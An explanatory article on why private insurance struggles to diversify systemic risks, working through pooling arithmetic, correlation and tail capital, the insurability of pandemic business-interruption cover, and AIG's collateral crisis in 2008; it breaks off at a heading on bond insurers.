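# Systemic risk and why private insurance cannot diversify against pandemics and financial crises

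## How insurance spreads losses, and why a common shock defeats it

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails together, either because one event damages all of its parts at once or because the failure of one part brings down others. Pandemics and financial crises are the standard examples. Households and firms would like to insure against both, but private insurers have mostly declined to cover either on a large scale. The usual explanation starts with the fact that an insurer can promise a large payment to the few customers who have a loss because many others paid premiums that year and had none. A pandemic or a banking collapse leaves hardly anyone without a loss.

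Economists, insurers and governments disagree about what follows from this. Some think private insurance cannot cover such risks. Others think investors would take them on for a high enough price. There is also a long argument over whether the state should backstop the losses or whether that would only encourage people to take more risk. All of these positions rest on basic probability and on a distinction between aggregate and systemic risk that writers on the subject often blur.

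### Premiums, pooling and capital

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance every year of losing $100,000 in a fire. Each firm's expected loss, the loss multiplied by its probability, is $1,000 a year. That figure is of little use to a firm on its own, because in any given year it loses either nothing or $100,000. If every firm instead pays $1,000 into a common fund in January and the fund pays for all the fires, the fund collects $10 million and can expect about 100 claims, which cost $10 million. The $1,000 payment is a premium, combining the risks in one fund is pooling, and the resulting reduction in uncertainty is diversification.

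The fund can count on something near 100 claims because of the law of large numbers. If losses are independent and have the same expected value μ, the probability that the average of N losses differs from μ by more than any fixed margin goes to zero as N grows. American car accidents roughly follow this pattern. The White House noted in *Catastrophe Risk Insurance* (2007), a chapter of its annual Economic Report of the President, that the national accident rate changed little from year to year, so a forecaster could confidently predict that about 4.5% of passenger cars would have an accident in the next year. Claims on federal flood insurance varied widely over the same period, even though the programme covered millions of properties, because one flood damages thousands of houses at once.

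Even with independent fires, claims exceed premiums in nearly half of all years, so the insurer needs capital, which is money beyond premiums. How much it needs depends on how far claims tend to stray from their average, as measured by the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation of one firm's loss, σ, is about $9,950. The standard deviation of the average loss over N independent firms is σ/√N, or $99.50 for 10,000 firms. The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to be able to survive all but the worst year in 200. If total claims follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, that worst year lies 2.58 standard deviations above the average, so the insurer needs about $256 of capital per policy, or $2.6 million for the whole pool.

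Shareholders supply this capital and expect a return on it, since they may lose it. In *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits*, Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz (2013) define the premium as the expected loss, plus the insurer's expenses, plus the return shareholders require on the capital behind the policy. If we ignore expenses and assume a required return of 8%, each firm pays about $20 for capital on top of its $1,000 expected loss. The markup, the ratio of the premium to the expected loss, is therefore 1.02. At the 15% pre-tax return the paper uses, it would be 1.04. For independent risks, the charge for capital is very small, and it shrinks further as the pool grows.

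### What correlation does to the pool

Now let the losses move together to some degree. Write ρ for the correlation between any two firms' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the total loss has N terms of σ², one for each firm, and N(N−1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of firms. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average loss, and taking the square root gives its standard deviation:

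σ√(ρ + (1−ρ)/N)

As N grows, the second term under the root shrinks toward zero while the first stays the same. The standard deviation therefore falls toward σ√ρ, which is zero only if ρ is zero.

With ρ = 0.1, the floor in the example is about $3,150 a policy, more than thirty times the figure for independent fires. The pool of 10,000 is already so close to this floor that adding another ten million firms would lower the figure by less than $2. However large the pool, it can be no more stable than a pool of 1/ρ independent policies, which is ten in this example.

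Much weaker correlations matter too. In *The Unholy Trinity*, Kousky and Cooke (2009) calculated the premium an insurer would have to charge to stay solvent in a nearly identical case, with 10,000 policies, a 1% chance of loss on each and a 1-in-200 standard. It was 1.26 times the expected loss for independent policies, 1.85 times at a correlation of 0.001 and 3.58 times at 0.01. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about risk aversion, homeowners with between about 38% and 99% of their wealth at risk in the house would rationally buy at 1.26 times the expected loss, but nobody would at 3.58 times. A market would produce lower multiples, because their model requires one year's premiums to supply the whole reserve. If shareholders put up the capital and charge 8% for it, a correlation of 0.01 raises the $1,000 premium to about $1,206.

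Kousky and Cooke's evidence on real losses is harder to discount. Flood claims in randomly chosen pairs of American counties had an average correlation of only 0.04, and for 91% of the pairs the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But when they added up the claims in groups of 100 random counties, the average correlation between two such groups was 0.23, and for groups of 500 it was 0.71. Local accidents cancel out in a large group, leaving the losses that the counties have in common. An insurer that compares its policies only two at a time can easily miss this shared risk.

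Pooling can still help members who face a common shock, because their separate losses average out even though the shock remains. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) models members who all suffer the same shock in differing proportions, on top of their own separate losses, and finds that sharing can lower their chance of ruin.

At the other extreme, suppose a single event strikes all 10,000 firms at once. Each year there is a 1% chance that every firm loses $100,000, and otherwise none loses anything. Each firm's chance of loss and expected loss are unchanged, but the fund now owes either nothing or $1 billion, and it has only $10 million in premiums. To survive a 1-in-200 year, it needs the other $99,000 per policy in capital. At 8%, that capital costs about $7,900 a year against an expected loss of $1,000, so the markup, meaning the full price divided by the expected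 loss, is nearly 9. A firm that set aside $99,000 of its own along with its premium would be just as safe, so pooling itself adds nothing.

A fund that saves the premiums from quiet years may still not have enough when the bad one comes, even though premiums and losses would balance on average over a few centuries. At $1,000 a year and without interest, it takes a hundred years to collect $100,000, and there is about a 40% chance that the event happens in the first fifty, when the fund holds at most half of what it owes. The Economic Report adds that saving is harder for a private company because its owners expect a market return on idle reserves and the government taxes the income from them.

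### Where the bell curve stops working

The figure of $256 for independent fires uses the normal distribution as an approximation. Using the exact probabilities for the number of fires changes the figure by less than $15. The approximation works because of the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent losses approaches a normal distribution. The theorem no longer applies when the losses share a common cause, however large the pool is.

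In the model in Vasicek (2002), *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, a borrower defaults when its assets are worth less than its debts. The value of those assets depends partly on the borrower's own luck and partly on a factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy. In any given state of the economy, defaults are independent, so by the law of large numbers the share of loans that default in a very large portfolio can be predicted almost exactly. But that share differs from one state of the economy to another, and nobody knows in advance which will occur. The distribution of losses on a large portfolio is therefore the distribution of the default rate across economic conditions, and it has a long tail of bad outcomes. Houser and Fok (2019) found that portfolios converge on this lopsided shape quickly, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the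 number of loans.

Using the bell curve anyway can produce a very large error. For loans with a 1% chance of default and a correlation of 0.4 between the borrowers' asset values, Vasicek calculated that a lender who wants to survive all but one year in 1,000 needs capital of 11 standard deviations. The bell curve gives 3.1. His figures imply a correlation of only about 0.08 between the losses themselves.

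The same thing happens in the example of the 10,000 firms. A correlation of 0.1 can arise if each firm has a 0.7% chance of loss in 99 years out of 100 and a 32% chance in the other, a crisis year. The average chance is still 1% and the standard deviation is still about $3,150. But the necessary capital is about $31,300 a policy, rather than the $8,100 a bell curve would imply, because the worst year in 200 is now a crisis year in which nearly a third of the firms claim.

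| How the losses arise | Standard deviation per policy | Capital for a 1-in-200 year | Yearly cost of capital at 8% | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $99.50 | $256 | $20 | 1.02 |
| ρ = 0.1, using the bell curve | $3,150 | $8,100 | $650 | 1.65 |
| ρ = 0.1, with a crisis year once a century | $3,150 | $31,300 | $2,500 | 3.5 |
| One event strikes every firm | $9,950 | $99,000 | $7,900 | 8.9 |

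The 1-in-200 rule also leaves out a common shock if it is rare enough. Suppose the event that strikes every firm has a chance of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 100. It is then too rare to affect the 1-in-200 loss, so the rule requires no capital against a possible loss of $1 billion. Expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst outcomes, includes the event. Over the worst 0.5% of years it comes to $40,000 a policy, because the event occurs in two fifths of those years. In simulations by Busse and colleagues with 10,000 policies, a crisis with a probability of 0.1% hardly changed the capital charge when it was set by a percentile of losses, but raised it roughly ninefold when it was set by expected shortfall. These calculations also assume that the size of the worst loss is known, but for some disasters, losses have such heavy tails that past averages are a poor guide to it.

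### Who else can take a share

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson argued that collecting many policies does not by itself explain why pooling works. He described offering a colleague a coin bet that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson thought this was a fallacy. A hundred bets make an overall loss less likely, but they also raise the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. He proved that a person who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might lead to should also refuse the series. That condition is strong. In *Adding Risks* (1999), Ross answered that accepting the series can be consistent with rational choice, and Whelan returned to the question in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (2024).

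Samuelson's remark about insurers holds despite the dispute. A company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its maximum possible loss. Its owners become safer if their number doubles too, because each then holds half as large a share of twice as many ships. In the example, the total loss of 10,000 independent firms has a standard deviation of about $1 million, a hundred times that of one firm. Pooling helps because 10,000 parties divide this total. According to *Introduction to Reprints of Risk and Uncertainty*, the paper influenced mathematical economists but apparently never reached people in property and casualty insurance, whom it most concerned.

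Even a single loss can be divided among many owners, which offers some help against a common shock. If a million investors divide the $990 million of capital in the example, each has $990 at stake, which someone with a varied portfolio can lose without much difficulty. *On a law of large numbers for insurance risks* (2016) shows formally that as an insurer optimally divides one catastrophic loss among more and more reinsurers or investors, the part it bears itself converges to the expected loss, a fixed sum. Spreading a common shock this way depends on finding enough people who are not already suffering from it.

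Cummins (2005), in *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?*, sorted risks by how widely an insurer must spread them. Locally insurable risks, such as those covered by private car insurance in the United States, need the least spreading. The policies are numerous and the losses are moderate and nearly independent, so one company can carry them with little capital per policy.

Globally insurable risks strike many people in one region but are independent between regions. Cummins's example is tornadoes in the American Midwest and in Australia. Local insurers buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from a company that pools the risks of many regions. This can greatly reduce the capital needed. Suppose 100 cities each have 10,000 firms and an independent 1% chance of a disaster that strikes every firm in the city. An insurer confined to one city needs $99,000 of capital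 per policy. A reinsurer covering all 100 cities has to prepare for four disasters in the same year, and needs $3,000 per policy.

Some events are too large even for reinsurers. Cummins cited estimates that a $100 billion disaster in Florida or California had a chance of about 1 in 100 each year. American property and casualty insurers held about $400 billion of capital in 2004, but it had to cover claims on every kind of policy in every state, so only a fraction was available for one catastrophe. The world's reinsurers had roughly another $400 billion at the end of 2005, which the Economic Report put at about 1% of the value of the world's stock markets. Only securities markets can diversify risks of this size, for instance through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Investors can bear this risk more easily because a hurricane has little effect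 on the rest of their portfolios.

Cummins placed globally undiversifiable risks at the top level. A severe earthquake in Tokyo, by an estimate he quoted, could cost between $2.1 trillion and $3.3 trillion, or 44% to 70% of Japan's yearly output, and he doubted that the world's securities markets could absorb all of it. He thought that terrorism on the largest scale might belong there too, partly because nobody can estimate its probability. His dollar figures are two decades old and markets have grown since, so a given disaster may now belong one level lower. But market growth does not make a pandemic that closes businesses in every country diversifiable, because such a pandemic leaves the reinsurer no unaffected region to balance against the others and cuts the profits of the companies whose shares investors own.

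### Aggregate risk and systemic risk

Pooling risk across a whole economy can remove individual risk, which strikes people independently, but it leaves aggregate risk, which is risk to the economy's total resources. Suppose two farmers share their harvests. If one harvest always fails when the other succeeds, the total is the same every year, so both can eat equally well in all years and there is no aggregate risk. If the total is two tonnes in some years and one in others, they can still agree on how to divide it, but no contract between them can give each a tonne in a lean year. A promise of grain in lean years will also cost more than its odds alone would justify, because everyone wants grain then and there is less of it. Cover against an aggregate loss would therefore carry some markup even if insurers had no expenses and paid no taxes.

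Systemic losses can come from common shocks or from contagion, in which one failure causes the next. Gaigall and Weber (2025), in *Jointly Exchangeable Collective Risk Models*, model these sources separately for an insurer's portfolio. The loss that firm j causes to firm i depends on four random quantities: one for a background shock common to the whole portfolio, one for each of the two firms, and one for the link between them. Older models did not include the link. In one version of the new model, only a firm that has itself been hit can pass a loss on, as with a computer virus.

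Systemic and aggregate losses overlap but are not the same. A computer virus could disable every client of one insurer yet barely reduce national income, so the loss would be systemic for the insurer but negligible in aggregate. A worldwide harvest failure would be an aggregate loss even if no farm's failure caused another's.

A pandemic involves both contagion and a common shock. The disease spreads from person to person, and a closed factory deprives its suppliers of income. But the common shock matters most to an insurer of lost business, because illness and closure orders stop firms in many countries within a few weeks. The world then produces less, and no arrangement for sharing losses can restore the missing output while the shock lasts.

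The 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, began in subprime mortgages, which Busse and colleagues point out were a relatively small part of the American property market. The initial losses alone posed no great aggregate risk. They became one as they spread between institutions that had lent to and traded with one another, until markets stood still for more than a month and output and employment fell. This difference is important for insurers because a company that has insured banks against defaults and cannot pay pushes those banks closer to default themselves, whereas a company that covers epidemics does not spread the disease by going bankrupt.

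## The insurers' case that pandemic losses exceed any private pool

When governments closed businesses in the spring of 2020, many owners found that their insurance did not cover the lost income. The industry replied that no private pool could have covered it. *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020) made this case in detail for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance and reinsurance companies. It concluded that private insurers can cover the deaths and medical bills of a pandemic but not the income that firms lose. The association's *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes* (Schernberg, 2026) again called the lost income uninsurable "in a traditional sense".

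The dispute is about business interruption insurance, which replaces income a firm loses while it cannot operate. Insurers have traditionally paid only if physical damage, such as a fire, caused the stoppage, and a virus leaves the building intact. They could easily write a contract without that condition, but the industry argues that they could not pay the resulting claims in a pandemic.

### The criteria of insurability

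Schanz and colleagues judged the risk against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982 and that insurers still use as a checklist.

| Criterion | What it requires | Finding for pandemic business interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness and independence | Losses are accidental and do not move together | Governments choose lockdowns, and firms lose income together |
| Maximum loss | The worst event does not ruin the insurer | Claims could ruin the pool |
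| Average loss | Each event costs a moderate amount | Only strict limits and exclusions could keep it moderate |
| Number of policies | The pool has many independent customers | Too few customers are independent |
| Information | Customers cannot exploit what the insurer does not know | The most exposed firms would buy, and might then take less care |
| Premium | It covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | Not economically viable |
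| Limits on cover | Customers still find the policy worth buying | Hard to define without physical damage |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | In the public interest, though compulsory cover could cause problems |
| Law | Cover is legal | Legal, though governments might rewrite the rules in a crisis |

Schanz and colleagues found that pandemic risk fails six of Berliner's nine criteria for insurability, when by his rule a single failure is enough. But that rule would also exclude hurricanes and terrorist attacks, which cause losses that are far from independent, and insurers cover both, though often with public support. Schanz and colleagues also accept that a risk is insurable whenever an insurer and a customer agree on the cover and the price. The six failures are not six separate arguments, because the lack of independence, the shortage of independent customers, the ruinous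 maximum loss and the high premium all follow from the fact that a pandemic strikes most firms at once.

The insurance broker Gallagher advertises an annual policy that covers income firms lose in a future pandemic. The industry's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that private insurers can sell only a limited amount of pandemic cover than as a claim that they can sell none.

### Lockdowns as deliberate acts

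Schanz and colleagues say pandemic losses are not random because governments decide which businesses to close, when and for how long. The cost also depends on a country's stock of masks and ventilators, how long its officials deny the danger and how much aid they pay out. Schanz and colleagues compare pandemics in these respects to wars, which most policies exclude.

Yet insurers regularly cover deliberate acts by outsiders. A homeowner can insure against burglary, for example, because neither the owner nor the insurer controls the burglar. Khanna, Fannin and Wei accordingly disagreed on this criterion in *On Insurability and Transfer of Pandemic Business Interruption Risk* (2021), written for the Casualty Actuarial Society. They argued that outbreaks and closure orders are accidental as long as the insurer sells the policy before the outbreak starts. Selling it later would be like selling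 life insurance to the terminally ill. They still judged the risk uninsurable, mainly because claims would be so highly correlated and so large.

A better version of the objection is what Richter and Wilson (2020), in *Covid-19*, call external moral hazard. Moral hazard normally means that customers take more risk once someone else bears the loss. Here the customer's government adds to the insurers' losses. It might keep restaurants closed for longer if insurers were paying the owners, or force insurers to pay for losses that their policies exclude. Richter and Wilson reported that eight American states had introduced bills to force such payments. Neither they nor Schanz and colleagues give an example of a government that prolonged a lockdown because firms had insurance. A policy with a parametric trigger based on infections would remove much of the problem, since it would pay when cases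 passed a threshold, whatever the government did.

It is also unclear how much of the loss governments caused. Schanz and colleagues attribute it almost entirely to official decisions. *Insurability of pandemic risks* (Gründl, Guxha and colleagues, 2021) cites two American studies that suggest different answers. Alexander and Karger found that stay-at-home orders greatly reduced spending in businesses that customers have to visit. Chetty and colleagues found that orders to reopen did little to restore spending or jobs, which suggests that people were staying away because of the virus. Insurers could estimate losses from this voluntary avoidance by modelling the spread of the disease. Insurance Europe, the industry's European federation, says models can predict that spread "with relative accuracy".

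### How large the loss is

Insurers argue that pandemics are uninsurable mainly because the losses are too large. In 2020 the World Bank expected the world economy to shrink by 5.2%, a loss of more than $4.5 trillion in output. Schanz and colleagues compare this with the roughly $1.6 trillion that the world's property and casualty insurers collect in premiums each year, and a similar amount that they hold as capital. Business interruption premiums were only about $30 billion a year, so insurers would need 150 years to collect $4.5 trillion from them. Even using every property and casualty premium, it would take almost three years, with nothing left to pay for damaged homes, car accidents or injured workers.

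The 150-year figure is a poor guide to what pandemic cover would cost, because existing business interruption premiums pay for fires and similar damage, and firms that wanted pandemic cover would pay an additional premium.

Lost output also differs from insured loss, as Schanz and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. Some of the fall in output comes from firms that stay open with fewer customers. Many firms would buy no cover, and those that bought it would have deductibles and limits. The early forecast was also too pessimistic. Gründl and colleagues cite a later International Monetary Fund estimate that the world economy shrank by 3.5% in 2020, which would reduce the $4.5 trillion to about $3 trillion.

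An American estimate comes closer to measuring insurable losses, but it looks too high. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade body, estimated that firms with fewer than 100 employees were losing between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. American property and casualty insurers had about $800 billion of capital in total, so on these figures full cover for small firms would have exhausted it in two or three months. But American output fell by $1.73 trillion at an annual rate between the first and second quarters of 2020, or about $144 billion a month. The association's estimate for small firms alone is about two to three times that, so it is better treated as a ceiling on possible claims than as a measure of what the economy lost.

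Even if we accept the $4.5 trillion estimate, the average annual cost is manageable. Schanz and colleagues report that industry experts expect a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. Spread over that period, the loss is about $110 billion to $150 billion a year, or 7% to 9% of property and casualty premiums and less than 0.2% of world output. Firms could afford the cover if insurers could collect this sum every year and be sure of having enough when the pandemic came.

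The obstacle is the capital needed to pay claims in the year of the pandemic. To guarantee payment from the start, insurers would need about $4.4 trillion beyond the first year's premiums, nearly three times the capital they now hold against all property and casualty claims. If shareholders required an 8% annual return, this capital would cost about $350 billion a year. The total price would be roughly $460 billion to $500 billion a year, or 3.3 to 4.1 times expected claims, and most of it would pay for the capital.

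If policies covered only a tenth of the $4.5 trillion in lost output, insurers would still owe $450 billion. That is more than a quarter of the industry's capital and about three times the $144 billion that insurers lost to natural catastrophes in 2017, one of the worst years of that decade. Insurers absorbed the 2017 losses, so they could presumably absorb a pandemic loss of similar size if their policies reliably limited it, but that would cover only about 3% of the lost output. Kraut, La Bonté and Richter (2025), in *Pandemic Risk Management and Insurance*, also base their case for involving both the public and private sectors on the size of potential losses.

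### Why life and health cover remain insurable

Pandemics cause many deaths at once, yet life insurers generally do not exclude them from coverage. Schanz and colleagues give several reasons. Epidemiologists have long records of excess mortality, meaning deaths above the normal number, so insurers can model it. Many life insurers also sell annuities, which pay an income until the customer dies, so a pandemic that raises claims on life policies also ends some annuity payments early. People who buy individual life insurance tend to be healthier than the general population, because insurers check their health first.

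Health insurers have a different kind of protection. Hospitals can treat only so many patients at a time, which limits claims, and they postpone routine operations during an outbreak. In many countries in 2020, the savings on other care more than offset the cost of treating Covid-19. A more severe pandemic could still be expensive, and one estimate from 2006 put American health insurers' possible losses at more than $30 billion.

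A pandemic strikes life insurance customers together, so it is misleading to call life and health risks "generally non-systemic", as Schanz and colleagues do. But even a terrible pandemic kills only a small proportion of those customers, and correlation is ruinous when it can make a large part of the pool claim at once. In a scenario modelled on the 1918 influenza, 1.9 million Americans die, including 5 of every 1,000 people with life insurance, and life insurers lose about a quarter of their capital. Losing half would take about 4.3 million deaths, or 13 for every 1,000 Americans. A lockdown, by contrast, can halt business at a large share of all insured firms.

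This conclusion also holds for the death toll that followed. The standard scenario in 2020 assumed 500,000 American deaths and a loss of $15 billion, or 3% of life insurers' capital. The actual toll passed one million. A proportional loss would be about $30 billion, or 6% of capital, which the industry could bear. However, a virus that killed several percent of working-age adults would threaten life insurers as well. The exception also applies to ordinary life and health policies, in which pandemic deaths are a small part of the total risk. A policy that paid only for pandemic deaths would be harder to insure.

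Before 2020, insurers expected a pandemic to hurt them mainly through their investments. Richter and Wilson report that industry scenarios based on the 1918 influenza and the 2002 SARS outbreak showed larger losses from financial markets than from claims. Markets did fall as predicted, but claims for business interruption and cancelled events surprised insurers, because some policies were vaguer than they had believed.

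### What insurers would charge

Gründl and colleagues asked what price insurers would want for pandemic cover. They started from the capital asset pricing model, in which investors demand extra return only for risk that they cannot diversify away. Their version also takes account of skewness, the lopsidedness that a small chance of a very large loss produces. In outline, the premium is

(expected claims + charge for covariance + charge for coskewness) / (1 + r)

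where r is the risk-free interest rate. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Coskewness measures whether claims are high when market returns are extreme.

A pandemic changes the market itself. Let X be the claims on one policy, R the market's return before pandemic losses, and L total pandemic losses as a share of the market's value. The market's actual return is then R − L, and its covariance with the claims is

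cov(X, R − L) = cov(X, R) − cov(X, L)

The more negative this is, the more investors charge. Pandemic claims cluster, so X is high when L is high, and the second term lowers the total. If claims are also high when shares fall, the first term is negative too. The premium rises further if pandemic claims coincide with claims on the insurer's other policies, such as those for unpaid trade debts or cancelled events.

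Richter and Wilson cite analysts who estimated that financial market movements in the first quarter of 2020 cut European insurers' solvency ratios, which compare their capital with the legal minimum, by 16 to 25 percentage points. Insurers still had well over the minimum. But if they had also sold pandemic cover widely, the claims would have arrived just as their capital was shrinking.

To estimate the price, Gründl and colleagues devised a policy for people whose jobs involve personal contact, such as restaurant staff. Once infections trigger it, the policy pays $2,000 a month for 12 months, or $24,000 in total. If a pandemic comes once a century, the expected claim is $240 a year.

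They then looked at how insurers price other disasters. Their data covered 1,118 American insurers from 2001 to 2010 and included home, car, commercial and special property policies. They estimated the markup by dividing premiums by the claims and expenses that insurers later paid. To measure the danger of a very bad year, they used county records of natural disasters to calculate each insurer's expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years. The main regression was

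ln(markup) = constant + 0.145 × ln(expected shortfall) + 0.0385 × ln(credit rating)

with further terms for differences between insurers and between years. A 10% higher expected shortfall went with a markup about 1.5% higher. In slides from February 2021, with less data, Gründl and colleagues had put this at 2.2%.

The estimated expected shortfall for the pandemic policy is $4.6 trillion across the whole industry. An insurer with 1% of the market would face $46 billion, and one with 3% would face $138 billion. The regression then gives markups of 4.4 and 5.2, higher than about four fifths of those in the sample. A worker would pay roughly $1,060 to $1,240 a year for the policy. That is at least 4% of income for someone in the lowest-paid quarter of American workers, who earned less than about $27,000.

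These markups are less certain than their narrow range suggests. The largest expected shortfall in the sample was $16.6 billion, so both estimates lie far outside the data. Results also differ widely by type of policy. The same calculation gives markups of 3.7 to 4.4 using the coefficients for special property insurance, 2.1 to 2.3 using those for homes and farms, and slightly less than 1 using those for commercial multiple-peril policies. A markup below 1 would mean that insurers charged less than they expected to pay.

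The regression also leaves out two of the three sources of extra price, covariance with the stock market and covariance with other claims. Neither had a significant effect on prices for natural disasters. This is expected, since a hurricane barely moves the stock market, but a pandemic would move it much more. Gründl and colleagues therefore regard their markup as a lower bound as far as claims on other policies are concerned.

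### Checking the loss estimate

The $4.6 trillion figure cannot be right. At $24,000 a claim, it would require about 190 million claimants, but the American labour force in early 2020 was about 165 million and included many people who could work from home.

The error probably comes from how Gründl and colleagues built the loss distribution. They used infection rates to predict new unemployment claims in each of 3,141 counties from February to June 2020, then scaled each county's figure up to the population of the United States. This treated each county's result as a possible national outcome, so a few badly hit counties produced enormous totals. To these results they fitted a log-normal curve, which has a long upper tail and no maximum, although the number of workers is limited. They note that leaving out negative predictions might have slightly overstated the number of claims, but the overstatement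 is large.

A tenth of their estimate is more realistic. It implies about 19 million claimants, close to the rise of roughly 17 million in American unemployment between February and April 2020. The expected shortfall would be $460 billion, and an insurer with 1% to 3% of the market would face $4.6 billion to $13.8 billion, which is within the range of the sample. The markup would fall only to between 3.2 and 3.7, because it depends so weakly on the size of the loss in the regression. That is about twice the median for natural disasters, 1.7, but close to the mean, 3.4, so pandemic cover would no longer look exceptional on price alone.

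Even after the correction, insurers would still be short of capital. A loss of $460 billion is more than half of the $800 billion that American property and casualty insurers held against all their other risks. A fifty-year pool like the one Gründl and colleagues also model would reduce the strain, but it would still have to borrow if the pandemic came early.

The corrected markup may also be too low to attract that capital. With a 1% chance of a pandemic each year, a markup of 3.2 to 3.7 would pay shareholders only about 2.2% to 2.7% a year for risking the full amount, plus any interest earned on it. If they wanted 8%, the markup would have to be nearly 9, as it was for the event that strikes all 10,000 firms. Investors have reason to ask for a higher return than they accept for hurricanes, since a pandemic could cause losses on their stocks at the same time.

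## Why sellers of protection fail in a financial crisis

In a financial crisis, an insurer's claims and investment losses have the same cause, whereas in a pandemic the investment losses are a side effect. A company that has promised to cover losses on bonds or mortgages usually owns bonds and mortgages too, and it may have to sell them to pay its customers when few people want to buy.

The standard contract for this kind of cover is the credit default swap, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller covers the loss if a named bond or similar security defaults. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, show that selling a swap is equivalent to borrowing money to buy the bond. Someone who borrows $50 at 5% interest and buys $50 of risky bonds paying 15% earns $5 if the bonds pay in full and loses heavily if they default. A company that insures the same bonds for a $5 fee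 has much the same gains and losses, but it needs no money at the start, so its accounts may barely show the risk.

A cautious seller could hold only cash and government bonds, which usually keep their value in a crisis. But if one crisis can trigger most of its contracts at once, the seller needs capital nearly equal to all the cover it has sold, as with the event that struck all 10,000 firms. Holding that much capital makes the cover very expensive. The sellers that failed had promised far more than they could pay at once.

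### AIG's two bets on housing

American International Group (AIG) sold life, property and business insurance to 76 million customers in more than 130 countries. At the end of 2007 it had $1.06 trillion in assets and $96 billion in equity, the part that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses. A subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, had also sold credit default swaps on $527 billion of debt. Counting the insured debt as an asset that AIG had borrowed to buy raises its ratio of assets to equity from 11 to 16.

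Most of these swaps, about $379 billion, served mainly to let European banks hold less capital, and they lost only 0.1% of their face value in 2008. The damage came from $78 billion of swaps on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by a pool of debts, in this case largely mortgages. The subsidiary decided at the end of 2005 to stop taking on more of this risk, but it completed the deals already under way. The managers of some insured CDOs could also replace old mortgages with the much worse ones that lenders made in 2006 and 2007. Dealers in such contracts normally hedge by buying protection from someone else, but AIG had no offsetting position that would gain if house prices fell.

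AIG ran short of cash before it had to pay for many defaults. Its contracts let customers demand cash as security when the insured asset lost market value, which is known as a collateral call. While AIG kept a high credit rating, Goldman Sachs could demand cash once its insured securities had fallen by more than 4%, and Société Générale could do so after a fall of more than 8%. If rating agencies downgraded AIG, these thresholds fell and the company owed more cash immediately.

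All three major credit rating agencies downgraded AIG on Monday, September 15, 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Demands on AIG for collateral rose by $8.6 billion from the previous Friday.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral AIG had paid | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
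| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

AIG's life insurance companies were meanwhile losing a similar amount on a different business. They lent bonds to banks, usually for a month, and took cash as security. Firms that lend securities typically put this cash into short-term investments so that they can return it quickly, but AIG had put 65% of it into securities whose value depended on house prices and household defaults. As the banks became worried about AIG, they returned the bonds and asked for their cash, $5.2 billion of it on September 15 alone, but AIG could not sell the mortgage securities at an acceptable price. It lost about $21 billion on this business in 2008, and without the rescue eight of its eleven largest American life insurers would have ended the year with negative capital. People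 with ordinary life policies and annuities from AIG were therefore exposed to the same fall in house prices as the banks that had bought its swaps.

On September 16 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The support available to the company eventually reached $182.3 billion, of which at least $58 billion went on the securities lending problem. To end the swaps on CDOs, the New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane III, which bought the insured securities from the banks for about 47% of their face value. The banks also kept the collateral that AIG had paid them. The Congressional Oversight Panel, in *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), complained that officials had not pressed private lenders hard enough to join a rescue and had not asked AIG's customers to accept less than full payment.

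The panel reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion. But the U.S. Treasury reported in *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* (2012) that the government recovered the full $182.3 billion plus $22.7 billion. This profit could suggest that AIG was sound and only short of cash, as its executives believed. The executives had described the insured securities as "money good", meaning that the securities would eventually pay in full.

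McDonald and Paulson traced the securities in Maiden Lane III to October 2014 and found that 59% had suffered write-downs. These came to 12% of the original face value, far less than market prices implied in 2008. At the same rate, the $78 billion of swaps would have cost AIG roughly $9 billion by 2014, with more write-downs possible on the third of the principal still outstanding. But by September 16, 2008, AIG's customers had demanded almost $34 billion in collateral. AIG needed the cash within days and could not wait years for prices to recover, as the government could.

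This makes crisis cover harder to sell than fire insurance, even for a company with enough money to pay the eventual claims. A homeowner cannot demand cash from an insurer when fires become more likely, but AIG's customers could make a very similar demand. They all did so at once because the same housing news reduced the value of all their securities.

If AIG had failed, its losses would have passed to the banks it insured. The direct losses look bearable, since none of the six banks with the largest claims had unpaid collateral worth more than 8% of its equity. But banks that lose equity often sell assets to bring down their ratio of borrowing to equity. McDonald and Paulson calculated that these six would have had to sell $312 billion of assets to restore their earlier ratios, which would have pushed prices down further. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the banks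 would have raised no new equity and would have restored the ratios in full. The banks would also have lost their protection against further falls in house prices, and outsiders could not have known which banks were in trouble.

### The bond insurers

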